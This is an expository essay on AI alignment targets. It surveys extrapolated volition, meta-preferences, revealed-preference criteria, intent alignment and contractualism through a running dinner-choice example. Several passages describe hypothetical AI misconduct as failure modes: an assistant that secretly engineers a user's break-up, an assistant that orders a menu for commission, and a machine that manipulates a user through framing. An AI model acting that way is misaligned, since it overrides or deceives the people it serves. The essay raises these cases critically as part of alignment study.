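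The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in the fuller sense, and proposes that a superintelligent machine should start by serving humanity's volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured for longer in each other's company.

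The main argument for serving what people would want on reflection is that today's moral views probably contain errors nobody has noticed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks could have avoided this mistake without knowing modern ethics by telling it to work out what they would want after learning more facts and hearing more arguments.

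Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but some extrapolated wishes might be incomprehensible to him.

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine is supposed to act only as far as they cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing about one particular future. If the outcome depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the machine leaves the options open. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, it stops safely instead of guessing.

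Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same document. He worried that if the machine began by requiring compromise, people would find it too hard to replace the rules with better ones. He therefore allowed the original rules into the starting design only if they would not hinder such changes. As a result, the 2004 proposal has no settled procedure for conflict.

Arbital gives a simpler answer, that the machine should act where people's wishes agree and leave the rest alone. If nearly everyone would want machines not to kill them, but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If people seemed to agree on nothing, Arbital recommends first suspecting the method of extrapolation. This advice is risky because designers could keep redefining "reflection" until they liked the result. Arbital acknowledges the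 danger and warns that after a dozen attempts, the remaining flaws would probably be hidden.

Giving weight to strong feelings would let a minority that cares deeply about animals protect them from a mostly indifferent majority, but it could also empower people who strongly want others to suffer. According to a note added in 2023, Thomas Cederborg showed how harmful this could be under one bargaining scheme, in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. If 1% of people wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand control of everything in exchange for not doing it.

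### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, starts from preferences people already have. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine infers most of a person's preferences, but its designers must first supply the right assumptions about what preferences are and how to combine them.

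The basic unit is a partial preference, a simple judgment made in a particular context that one thing is better than another, such as Mara's thought that a proper dinner beats a snack. She can also have meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about sugar. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises a procedure in which the machine sorts all these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its method after each level, until it has a utility function over entire histories of the world.

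Suppose Mara's only relevant meta-preference is to stick to plans she made with a clear head. The machine would process this first and then give her noon preference more weight than her preference at the shop, so the result would favour the salad. If she also had a higher-level wish not to let her plans spoil time with friends, the result might change on a day when a friend invited her in for a doughnut.

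An earlier sketch of the idea, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person herself, at some level, endorses calling it one. On this view, whether Mara's impatience is an error or part of what she cares about depends on what she thinks of it.

The sketch uses two dessert examples to show why several levels are needed. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, offered apple or blueberry pie, supposedly ordered apple. When the waitress said there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like that, because an option they reject shouldn't affect their choice between the others. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake does the same thing, since she would take a smaller slice if the largest were gone. She would happily defend her choice, so her meta-preference for consistency needs an exception,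 which a preference one level higher provides.

The weakest part of the sketch is that it gives higher-level preferences priority over lower-level ones. A gay man brought up to be ashamed of his attractions may sincerely wish he didn't have them, and this rule would put that wish ahead of the attractions. With more information and less fear he might drop the wish, but then his meta-preferences need idealising too, and the machine must again work out what he would want on reflection. The machine could also influence the answer by choosing which questions to ask. The sketch's suggested safeguard is to use only evidence that the machine can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

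### Repairing a circular preference

A more modest idealisation only makes a person's preferences consistent with one another. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that machines should, where possible, follow explicit principles that people accept instead of copying their behaviour. As an example, they cite studies in which people fully agreed with transitivity as a rule but still chose intransitively, sometimes in cycles, especially when there were many options and the situation kept changing. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that these people have usually lost track, and that a machine that reproduced their cycles would be copying their confusion.

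They recommend a method that Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses the transitive hull of a person's answers, which is the answers plus everything that follows from them by transitivity. The program asks her to compare two options, adds whatever her answers now imply, and picks its next question from the pairs that are still undecided. If she prefers A to B and B to C, it records that she prefers A to C without asking. With ten options, it might need as few as nine questions instead of 45.

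The final ranking can't contain a cycle. But the program prevents cycles by not asking the questions that would reveal them, so it never learns whether she would have chosen C over A. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. For her, the order of the questions determines the ranking:

| Pairs the program asks about | Pair it skips | Final ranking, best first |
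|---|---|---|
| Onions or pineapple; pineapple or mushrooms | Onions or mushrooms | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |
| Pineapple or mushrooms; mushrooms or onions | Pineapple or onions | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Mushrooms or onions; onions or pineapple | Mushrooms or pineapple | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |

Each topping comes first once. The method is reasonable for a long questionnaire where the most likely problem is an occasional mistaken answer, but if her preferences really are circular, it gives her an arbitrary ranking that looks like her own. A better method would ask the third question anyway, show her the cycle, and let her decide which answer to give up. One of Arbital's suggestions is similarly to work out what she would ask for if she understood that her preferences were circular. If her answer would depend too much on how someone explains the cycle to her, the machine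 could offer all three toppings at once, give her the one she would enjoy most, or leave the choice to her.

An agent is justified in correcting a person's choices to fit an axiom of rational choice because she accepts the axiom herself. This justification doesn't extend to people who stand by both of their choices in the Allais gambles.

### One informed self or several

Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch, but he had earlier raised one of the main objections to its most ambitious form. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he doubted that anyone could fully know, from a single standpoint, all the lives a person might lead. Some lives can only be fully known by living them. Part of growing up in a closed religious community, for example, is not knowing what it's like to live anywhere else. An adviser who remembered being a musician in a city could not also experience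 life in the community as its members do. If she lived each life in turn and forgot the others, she would still have to compare them afterwards, and it isn't clear that there is a neutral way to do so.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that becoming fully informed could change a person's character so much that her actual self might have no reason to accept her informed self's judgment. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem in a later example, where Fred is a hunter-gatherer. Fred would need years of education before he could help design an AI, and the Fred of today might not recognise the man he would become.

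An adviser need not share the tastes of the person she advises, so Lonnie's adviser doesn't have to be thirsty. Many real decisions need little idealisation, and Lonnie needs only one fact. For larger changes, Yudkowsky gives the ideal self less authority the further it is from the actual person, and reduces its power to demand things faster than its power to object. If people's remote future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fair reason not to destroy the cheesecake that already exists. When one human helps another, he thinks the helper should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, which leaves little room for acting against that person's present wishes.

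Even one person learning a fixed set of facts may end up with different desires depending on the order in which she learns them. Railton suggests getting from A, the actual person, to A+, her fully informed counterpart, by a series of small corrections. He admits that this works only if their order makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". Suppose Ines cares equally, and for their own sake, about the animals at a donkey sanctuary and the patients at a children's hospital, and wrongly believes that both places have enough staff. Whenever she vividly learns how bad things are at one place, half of her concern for the other moves to it. After learning about both, she will care more about whichever she learned about last.

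| | Sanctuary | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After learning about the sanctuary, then the hospital | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| After learning about the hospital, then the sanctuary | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Ines ends up with the same true beliefs either way, but different values. This also casts doubt on another of Railton's suggestions, that all of a person's beliefs together might nearly determine her desires.

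Even if Ines is overreacting to the latest news, repeated exposure to the facts, as in Brandt's therapy, would not cure her. If she kept hearing the two facts alternately, her concern for the sanctuary would swing between about one third and two thirds forever. To get a stable answer, somebody would have to decide how strongly each fact ought to move her, which is already a judgment about what matters. Ines's rule is artificial, but some real cases probably resemble hers, since there is evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked.

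A machine could respond by simulating many orders and acting only on what the results have in common. Both orders leave Ines with at least 37.5% of her concern on each cause, so her assistant could help her support both and ask her about the remainder. Railton would accept that the results can differ, since he allows that several options may be equally good for a person. But the machine gets no guidance where the results differ, which is likely to be on the hardest decisions.

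### When the parts of a person disagree

*The self-unalignment problem* questions whether the person reflecting is a single agent. It models a human as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some process that turns the parts' goals into action. What a person wants could then mean the result of that process, the goals of the individual parts, or the result of a better process, and serving any of these can go wrong.

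Suppose someone asks an AI to make her more productive. If it serves only the request, it might make her stop caring about her friends and hobbies, because they compete with work for her attention. If it instead serves the parts of her beneath the request, it might override what she asked for. In the essay's example, she asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that she would eventually want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to cause the break-up.

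Adding meta-preferences may only move the conflict up a level. One version of Mara might like keeping to her plans and approve of being disciplined, while another likes treats and approves of being easy-going. Each combination is stable because that version of Mara approves of the preferences she has. Mara could arrive at either through reflection, and she may have no further preference to settle which is right.

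Giving every part more time to think before they negotiate can also favour some parts over others, because some may gain more from the extra thought. The essay cites a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off in its own view without making another worse off, then over time the machine must favour the parties whose beliefs better predict what it observes. Applied to the parts of one person, the theorem implies that a part with good goals could lose influence because it is bad at forecasting.

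The essay argues that coherent extrapolated volition at least aims at this problem but is far too vague to turn into a training objective. Acting only on what the parts agree about would again help a little, since both versions of Mara would refuse a poisoned doughnut. But they disagree about dinner, so any assistant that acts for her there has to settle the conflict somehow, even if its designers never chose a method.

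### Whose way of reflecting

Recent work has therefore turned to the method of reflection. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that advanced AIs will constantly have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do so. For example, two people could start from the same moral concepts and disagree about medical experiments on pigs because they refine those concepts differently. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reflect as humans do. He thinks it will be harder to make sure that they actually do, because in philosophy, and especially in ethics, no experiment can show when the reasoning has gone wrong.

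Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, show how much can depend on the method of reflection. In their example, if you learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you haven't learned that the belief is false, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Some philosophers argue that learning about evolution undermines certain values, such as the desire for retribution, in the same way, because evolution selected for reproductive success and not moral truth. A fully informed person would know this history. One way of reflecting would lead her to give up retribution, another would lead her to keep it, and a third, which applies the argument to every value, would leave her with no values to align a machine to. Dale and Saad add that an AI might revise its values in response to such an argument whether or not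 the argument is sound.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that people disagree about how to do philosophy as well as about its conclusions. The commenter argues that an AI's designers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to use with the older question of whom to align an AI to, and takes no firm position on either.

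He thinks designers can put off much of the problem by building AIs that follow instructions and by leaving most open-ended reflection to people. But he doubts they can put off the question of manipulation. To get Mara's considered opinion, an AI has to describe the choice to her, and it may be able to predict that one fair-sounding description will lead her to say salad and another will lead her to say doughnuts.

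## Respecting the choices people actually make

An assistant that works out what Mara would say on reflection has to choose how she reflects, and that choice can determine the answer. It could instead leave the decision to her, and order doughnuts if she asks for them at three. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the first design to a political trustee, who does what they judge to be in their voters' interest, and the second to a delegate, who does what their voters tell them. A trustee assistant serves Mara's hidden or considered preferences, while a delegate acts on her choices and instructions, including those that look like errors.

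### The case for deferring

One argument for deferring is that outsiders can't establish which choices are mistakes. To call the doughnuts a mistake, someone needs a reason to trust Mara's choice at noon over her choice at three. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) describes a dispute of this kind. Some people trust the earlier choice because no temptation was present to weaken the person's self-control. Others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Mara's behaviour fits both views. Horter and colleagues avoided this problem only by deciding in advance which answers were sound.

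A mistake about this is also hard to correct. If an assistant wrongly concludes that Mara asks for doughnuts out of impatience, it can dismiss her complaints about the salad as more impatience.

The other argument is that people have a claim to run their own lives. A woman's friends may be right that she is marrying the wrong man, but that doesn't entitle them to stop the wedding. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that economists can defer to people out of respect for their autonomy while accepting that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a similar rule in a specification of how a language model should behave. If a user may have overlooked a risk, the model should explain it and then respect her choice, because she has to live with the consequences. This argument covers only her own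 decisions, and it doesn't settle whether a machine that is sure she is wrong should let her switch it off, as in the off-switch game.

### Choices that never reverse

Deferring to someone is easy until her choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting them where they agree and leaving the rest undecided.

They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and the ancillary condition *d* is anything that may affect the choice without being part of what is chosen, such as the time of the decision or the order of a list. To tell the two apart, they imagine somebody else choosing on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person decides would no longer apply, so it is an ancillary condition. They don't count hunger as an ancillary condition, because it affects how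 much the food is worth to Mara no matter who orders it. Her choices therefore conflict only if she switches because of the hour, not because she has become hungrier.

Write *C*(*X*, *d*) for the options she would be willing to choose in a situation. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x P\* y*, when

$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

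In other words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*, whatever else is available and however the choice is presented. To apply this, the assistant has to predict what she would do in situations she has never faced, so it still needs a model of her behaviour, but it doesn't need to know which parts of that behaviour are errors.

| Options | What Mara chooses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Salad or no dinner | Salad at every hour | Salad is better |
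| Doughnuts or no dinner | Doughnuts at every hour | Doughnuts are better |
| Salad or doughnuts | Salad before one o'clock, doughnuts after | None |

The more steeply she discounts, the more she must prefer one meal before the criterion ranks it above the other. If we count only decisions between noon and three, she would always choose the doughnuts over a salad worth less than 9, and would always choose a salad worth more than 18. Salads worth anything in between, including hers, worth 10, are unranked against the doughnuts. If she discounted a tenth as steeply, dividing each reward by 1 + 0.1 × delay, only salads worth between about 6.9 and 7.2 would be unranked, and hers would rank above the doughnuts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches ordinary revealed preference as a person's inconsistencies shrink.

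The criterion never produces a cycle, even if the customer's choices do. Suppose she prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, and picks onions when all three are available. Then onions rank above pineapple and pineapple above mushrooms, but onions and mushrooms are unranked because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. One topping ranks below another only if she never chooses it when the other is available. In a cycle, every topping would rank below another, so she could choose nothing from the full menu.

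Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more options than this one without overruling some choice. Ranking the salad above the doughnuts, for example, would overrule Mara's choice at three.

### What the assistant may do

If the salad restaurant closes early, the assistant can order doughnuts, because Mara always prefers them to going hungry. It can also leave out a dish she never chooses over another on the list. Thoma's example is a cafeteria customer who never takes the liquorice, wherever the staff put it. But the assistant can't claim to improve Mara's dinner by replacing doughnuts with salad, or the reverse.

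This criterion is weaker than an instruction to order the doughnuts because it treats both meals as acceptable. The assistant therefore needs another rule, such as following Mara's most recent request. That rule is plausible, but it becomes harder to defend if she says at noon, "Don't let me buy doughnuts, whatever I tell you later."

Armstrong's procedure might let this wish about her own choices settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel disagree because she is still deciding away from the doughnuts, and the dispute is about whether distance makes a decision better. Asking her which decision to trust only adds another decision that she could disagree with.

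The same caution applies to the data that developers collect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that machine learning often forces people to choose between options they can't compare. It describes a model in which people first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then choose among them by a secondary criterion, often partly at random. A system that learns only from the final choice will treat a tie-breaker as a preference. An assistant could instead learn the shortlist and let Mara pick between the two meals.

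### Judging opportunities instead of outcomes

The economist Robert Sugden and his co-authors have argued against the idea that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. By this criterion, an arrangement is better for a person if it keeps all her existing options and adds another worth having.

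In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this to choosing a pension. A thirty-year-old can reasonably want a larger pension without knowing whether at eighty she will spend it on a cruise, on care or on stray dogs.

One person's opportunities in a market depend on what others will trade, so Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, asks whether an arrangement blocks any exchange that people could carry out together and might all want. If Ana has a bicycle and Ben has money, a ban on trade fails this test because they might both want to exchange the bicycle for $50. A market where anyone can buy or sell the bicycle for $50 passes, even though it leaves out a sale at $60, because Ben would have no reason to pay $10 more. Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium passes a stronger version of the test, which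 also applies to every smaller group within the economy. The proof requires choices to be predictable enough for prices to balance supply and demand, but not to be consistent.

By this standard, an assistant helps Mara if it finds a café that will deliver a salad at three, and makes her worse off if it hides the doughnut shop from her map. But Thoma points out that Sugden's criterion can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other, so it couldn't rank Mara's options before and after a noodle bar replaced the doughnut shop. Fumagalli argues that opportunities are no more reliable or informative than preferences as a basis for judging welfare.

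Mara may also want fewer opportunities. At noon she might ask the assistant to keep the doughnut shop off her route. Sugden acknowledges that he says little in his book about people who want to restrict their own future choices, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often they recognise self-control problems in themselves.

A related objective, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens around her. *AvE* (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without inferring her goal. In its experiments, goal inference worked better when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, but empowerment could help more when the list was long or wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant fills in the predictable parts and leaves the important design decisions to the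 programmer.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough period, increasing a person's empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across many goals the person might have. This is some reassurance that empowerment helps people get what they want, but the result guarantees nothing about Mara's own goals. The proof also assumes that she is well described as maximising a reward function, which is doubtful for someone whose preferences change by the hour.

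### Trying to do what the person wants

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. This definition, which Christiano now calls intent alignment, puts less weight on whether the AI gets the answer right.

The definition of alignment concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If the AI buys someone apples because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges, it is aligned but mistaken. It could also misunderstand her psychology and remain aligned. An AI with the right motive would consider whether to ask her, given how much the choice matters to her, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

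This rules out an assistant that steers Mara towards doughnuts because the shop pays it a commission. But it doesn't decide between an assistant that orders the doughnuts and one that holds her to the salad, if both sincerely believe they are doing what she wants. In the fruit example, the AI is wrong about a fact, because she prefers oranges. But Mara gives different answers at noon and at three, so asking her doesn't settle what she wants.

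Christiano doesn't claim to have solved this. He writes that "what H wants", where H is the person the AI serves, is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. The definition is most useful when a rough idea of what people want is enough. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he describes an AI that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. We can tell that this AI isn't trying to do what people want without resolving cases like Mara's dinner.

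### Whoever writes the menu

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no ranking in the cases where people most need one. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that the criterion is so strict that its ranking can be incomplete. If someone chooses one option over another but reverses that choice in even one situation that counts, the criterion leaves the two options unranked.

A persuasive assistant could make this worse. Considering more situations can only remove rankings from the criterion. If some sales pitch could persuade Mara to skip dinner, and that situation counts, even the salad no longer ranks above no dinner. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if every conceivable situation counts, people's choices might be so inconsistent that they are almost useless as a guide. They suggest leaving out situations in which the person is confused or manipulated, but somebody has to decide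 which ones those are.

A more serious problem is that the assistant also presents the options Mara chooses between. Suppose it knows that at one o'clock, when she is indifferent, she will take whichever meal comes first on its list. If it puts the doughnuts first to earn a commission, she chooses doughnuts, and the criterion can't count this as a harm. Bernheim and Rangel show that changing only an ancillary condition, such as the order of a list, always has an ambiguous effect on welfare. Sugden's criterion doesn't count it as a harm either, because both lists contain the same meals.

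The assistant has to list one meal first, so it can't avoid influencing her simply by promising to respect her choice. The best case for deferring to her is that the choice is hers, but that case is weaker when the assistant has arranged the menu to produce that choice. Christiano's definition does better here because it takes the assistant's motive into account, but even a well-meaning assistant will influence her through the order it picks.

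Options can also change what people want. Sugden considers a new hypermarket that changes its customers' tastes, and then those of their neighbours. He concedes that his book didn't consider such indirect effects.

### Choices made under a misunderstanding

As a partial remedy, Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices where the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit, so it is better to consult the choices they make when they notice the cars.

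On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood something when making it and chooses differently when better informed. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from a simple test of what the person knew, or from psychology and neuroscience. Most choices made by young children and people with severe dementia may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel allow others to decide for them, using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

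The remedy applies to Mara's route but not to her choice between meals, because she understands what both meals are. At noon, she takes the short way because she wrongly expects to walk past the shop without stopping. The assistant can correct this by telling her that she will probably stop for doughnuts. If she then takes the longer route, the assistant has helped her carry out her noon choice without deciding that the salad is better.

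Sugden objects that excluding mistaken choices brings back the idea of a preference the person would have had if she had reasoned correctly. He accepts that this can be harmless. In an example he takes from Bernheim, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, having forgotten that it contains pears. If she had looked inside, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples.

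His harder case is an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues. They asked people what an investment was worth to them today, describing it either by its final payout or by its rate of return. An investment of $100 for 20 years at 5% a year, for example, pays about $265. A person might value this investment more when she hears the payout than when she hears only the rate. If she also misunderstands compound interest, the researchers treat her valuation based on the payout as correct.

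Sugden replies that investment firms use both descriptions, and neither is more correct. The researchers' conclusion makes sense if Norma first works out the payout and then decides what it is worth to her. An ordinary person may not reason this way, so there may be no separate false belief to remove. Thoma defends the method, as long as economists discard only clear mistakes and start from the person's own interests. Sugden answers that a person's sense of what matters to them may depend on context just as much as their choices do.

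Sugden is right that the remedy reintroduces judgements of error. But these are narrower than a judgement that Mara should want salad, and an assistant can often check them with the person. It can show Norma the fruit, or tell her that the investment pays $265, and see whether she changes her mind. If she understands both descriptions and still values them differently, the assistant has no misunderstanding to correct.

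Sugden accepts some policies that correct people's errors, as long as those people acknowledge the errors. Most people would admit they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator that makes companies display the important clauses. He doubts that the same argument justifies fuel-economy rules for cars, because buyers who have seen the fuel costs may not believe they are ignoring those costs.

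## Following standards people could agree on

At one o'clock Mara will take whichever meal her assistant lists first, so the assistant can't learn from her choices what order to use. But she, the restaurants and the assistant's developer could still agree on a rule, such as listing the nearest meal first and accepting no payment for a higher position. None of them would need to know which meal she really prefers.

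The fourth answer to what alignment requires extends this idea to everything an assistant does. The assistant follows standards that the people it affects could agree on. It still learns about their preferences but no longer aims to maximise them.

### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broad case for this change. They say current practice is based on the assumptions that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

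They object to the first because a preference records only that one option ranks above another, not why. Suppose two customers both prefer salad, one because it is healthy and the other because it is quick. If the kitchen is running an hour late, an assistant that knows only their rankings can't tell which of them would now want something else. Some values also can't readily be compared, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides. The second stage produces her preferences, which therefore depend on her values and may be incomplete.

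The second assumption rests partly on the argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into a sure loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. They add that many utility functions would take too much computation to maximise exactly, and that consistent preferences can still be unacceptable.

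One objection to aligning a machine with people's preferences is that preferences change, depend on context and respond to pressure. Someone with few opportunities may stop wanting what she can't have, and a machine that served her remaining wishes would help keep her opportunities limited. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want.

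Richer models of preferences might answer the first two objections, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several, including models that score each value separately. The third objection is harder to answer this way, since Mara's assistant had every number behind her two rankings and still couldn't determine which one to follow.

### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. People already rely on such standards with each other. A taxi driver can serve a passenger well without knowing whether her wishes are consistent, because they both know he should take a sensible route, tell her if a bridge is closed and not run up the meter.

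Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works like this, although its developers describe it as learning preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how well each one follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than which one they would want for themselves, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading but points out that the evidence is fixed when developers collect it. If the standard later changes, the chatbot will keep following the old one.

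Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant should stay uncertain about what a person wants and not assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. If her choice is hard, it should help her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It should give weight to her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without steering them. It should also respect other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of revenge and refuse to help him harm someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide the actual standards.

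Mara may have no consistent utility function, but she can still consider reasons for and against a rule. She wants different meals at noon and at three, yet at both times she can agree that her assistant shouldn't lie to her. The assistant still has to learn what she likes, and it may misread her. But a mistake about her tastes does less damage when the standard limits what the assistant may do based on a guess.

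### Principles no one could reasonably reject

This proposal is based on contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from a fair agreement among the people they govern. In one version, self-interested people bargain, and each accepts the result because it leaves her better off than having no agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable if no one could reasonably reject it, given that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too.

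Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which adding up preferences and looking for a justification lead to different decisions. Most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, so a simple count favours building it. A copyright holder could object that it takes her work without permission. On Scanlon's view, each user can weigh only his own small loss of entertainment against her complaint, and the number of users doesn't automatically outweigh it. Developers might therefore give copyright holders a veto.

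Contractualists don't need everyone to share a scale of value. People can accept the same rule for different reasons, and they can agree on general requirements without ranking every outcome. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group run its own AI system, as long as it affects nobody outside the group. They hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards for systems that do harm outsiders.

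*Against Coercion* (2026) notes that even experts in ethics don't agree on one list of values. Their disagreement is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write one standard for every AI system. It is a weaker objection to the narrower proposal, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that a dinner-booking assistant shouldn't take bribes.

### When a quick rule can replace a negotiation

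Nobody can convene all the affected people for every decision. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply resource rationality to moral decisions. They propose that AI systems approximate the agreement those people would reach, and work harder on the approximation only when the extra effort is worthwhile.

The method that takes the most effort is to have people actually bargain, as they do in legislatures and citizens' assemblies. A machine could instead simulate the bargaining, or work out what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. Applying a rule from an earlier agreement takes the least effort, and is good enough when the case is familiar and the stakes are low. An unusual or serious case calls for simulated bargaining, and real bargaining matters most when a new situation involves many parties who need a definite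 agreement.

In their formal version, the machine chooses the method *m* that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right].$$

Here *x*<sub>m</sub> is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u*<sub>i</sub> is how much person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. For example, the product is 9 if two people gain 3 units each, but 5 if one gains 5 units and the other gains 1.

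Suppose two flatmates share a kitchen. On an ordinary evening, following the house rule yields an expected product of 8 and takes effort worth 0.1, while simulating a negotiation yields 9 and takes effort worth 2. After subtracting effort, the rule is better, by 7.9 to 7. On an evening when one of them has guests, the rule might yield only 3, and simulating a negotiation would then be better, by 7 to 2.9.

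A weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units used to measure each person's utility, which are arbitrary. If one flatmate's utility were measured in units a tenth as large, her gains would be ten times bigger, and on the ordinary evening the two methods would score 79.9 and 88. The machine would now simulate a negotiation, though nothing about the flatmates had changed. Designers therefore need a common scale for everyone's gains and the effort of thinking, and people without consistent preferences may have no utilities to put on it. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their proposal, and say that much of the proposal would still hold if Scanlon's test replaced mutual benefit.

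They also tried the idea on four language models, using prompts instead of the formula. The main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard ones, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects.

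Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Models told to simulate bargaining were almost always right but wrote the most. A third group was told to consider how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, then pick a method. These models usually chose rules for the easy cases, and fell between the other two groups in accuracy and in how much they wrote. The smallest model benefited most.

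Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves and treated the contractualist solution as correct. Their results are evidence that language models can apply contractualism and save effort by doing so, but not that contractualism gives the right answers.

### What a ranking leaves out

A machine that simulates what people would agree to needs information about what they would say in the negotiation, which a list of their preferences doesn't contain. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which give values and norms an explicit structure. These models could record information that a preference ranking omits.

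People have reasons for their values. A person might value her health so that she can be there for her children. One value can also support another, as honesty supports trust. Acts can mean something to other people, too. Applause shows appreciation, and a model that treats it as a private taste for clapping leaves out that meaning.

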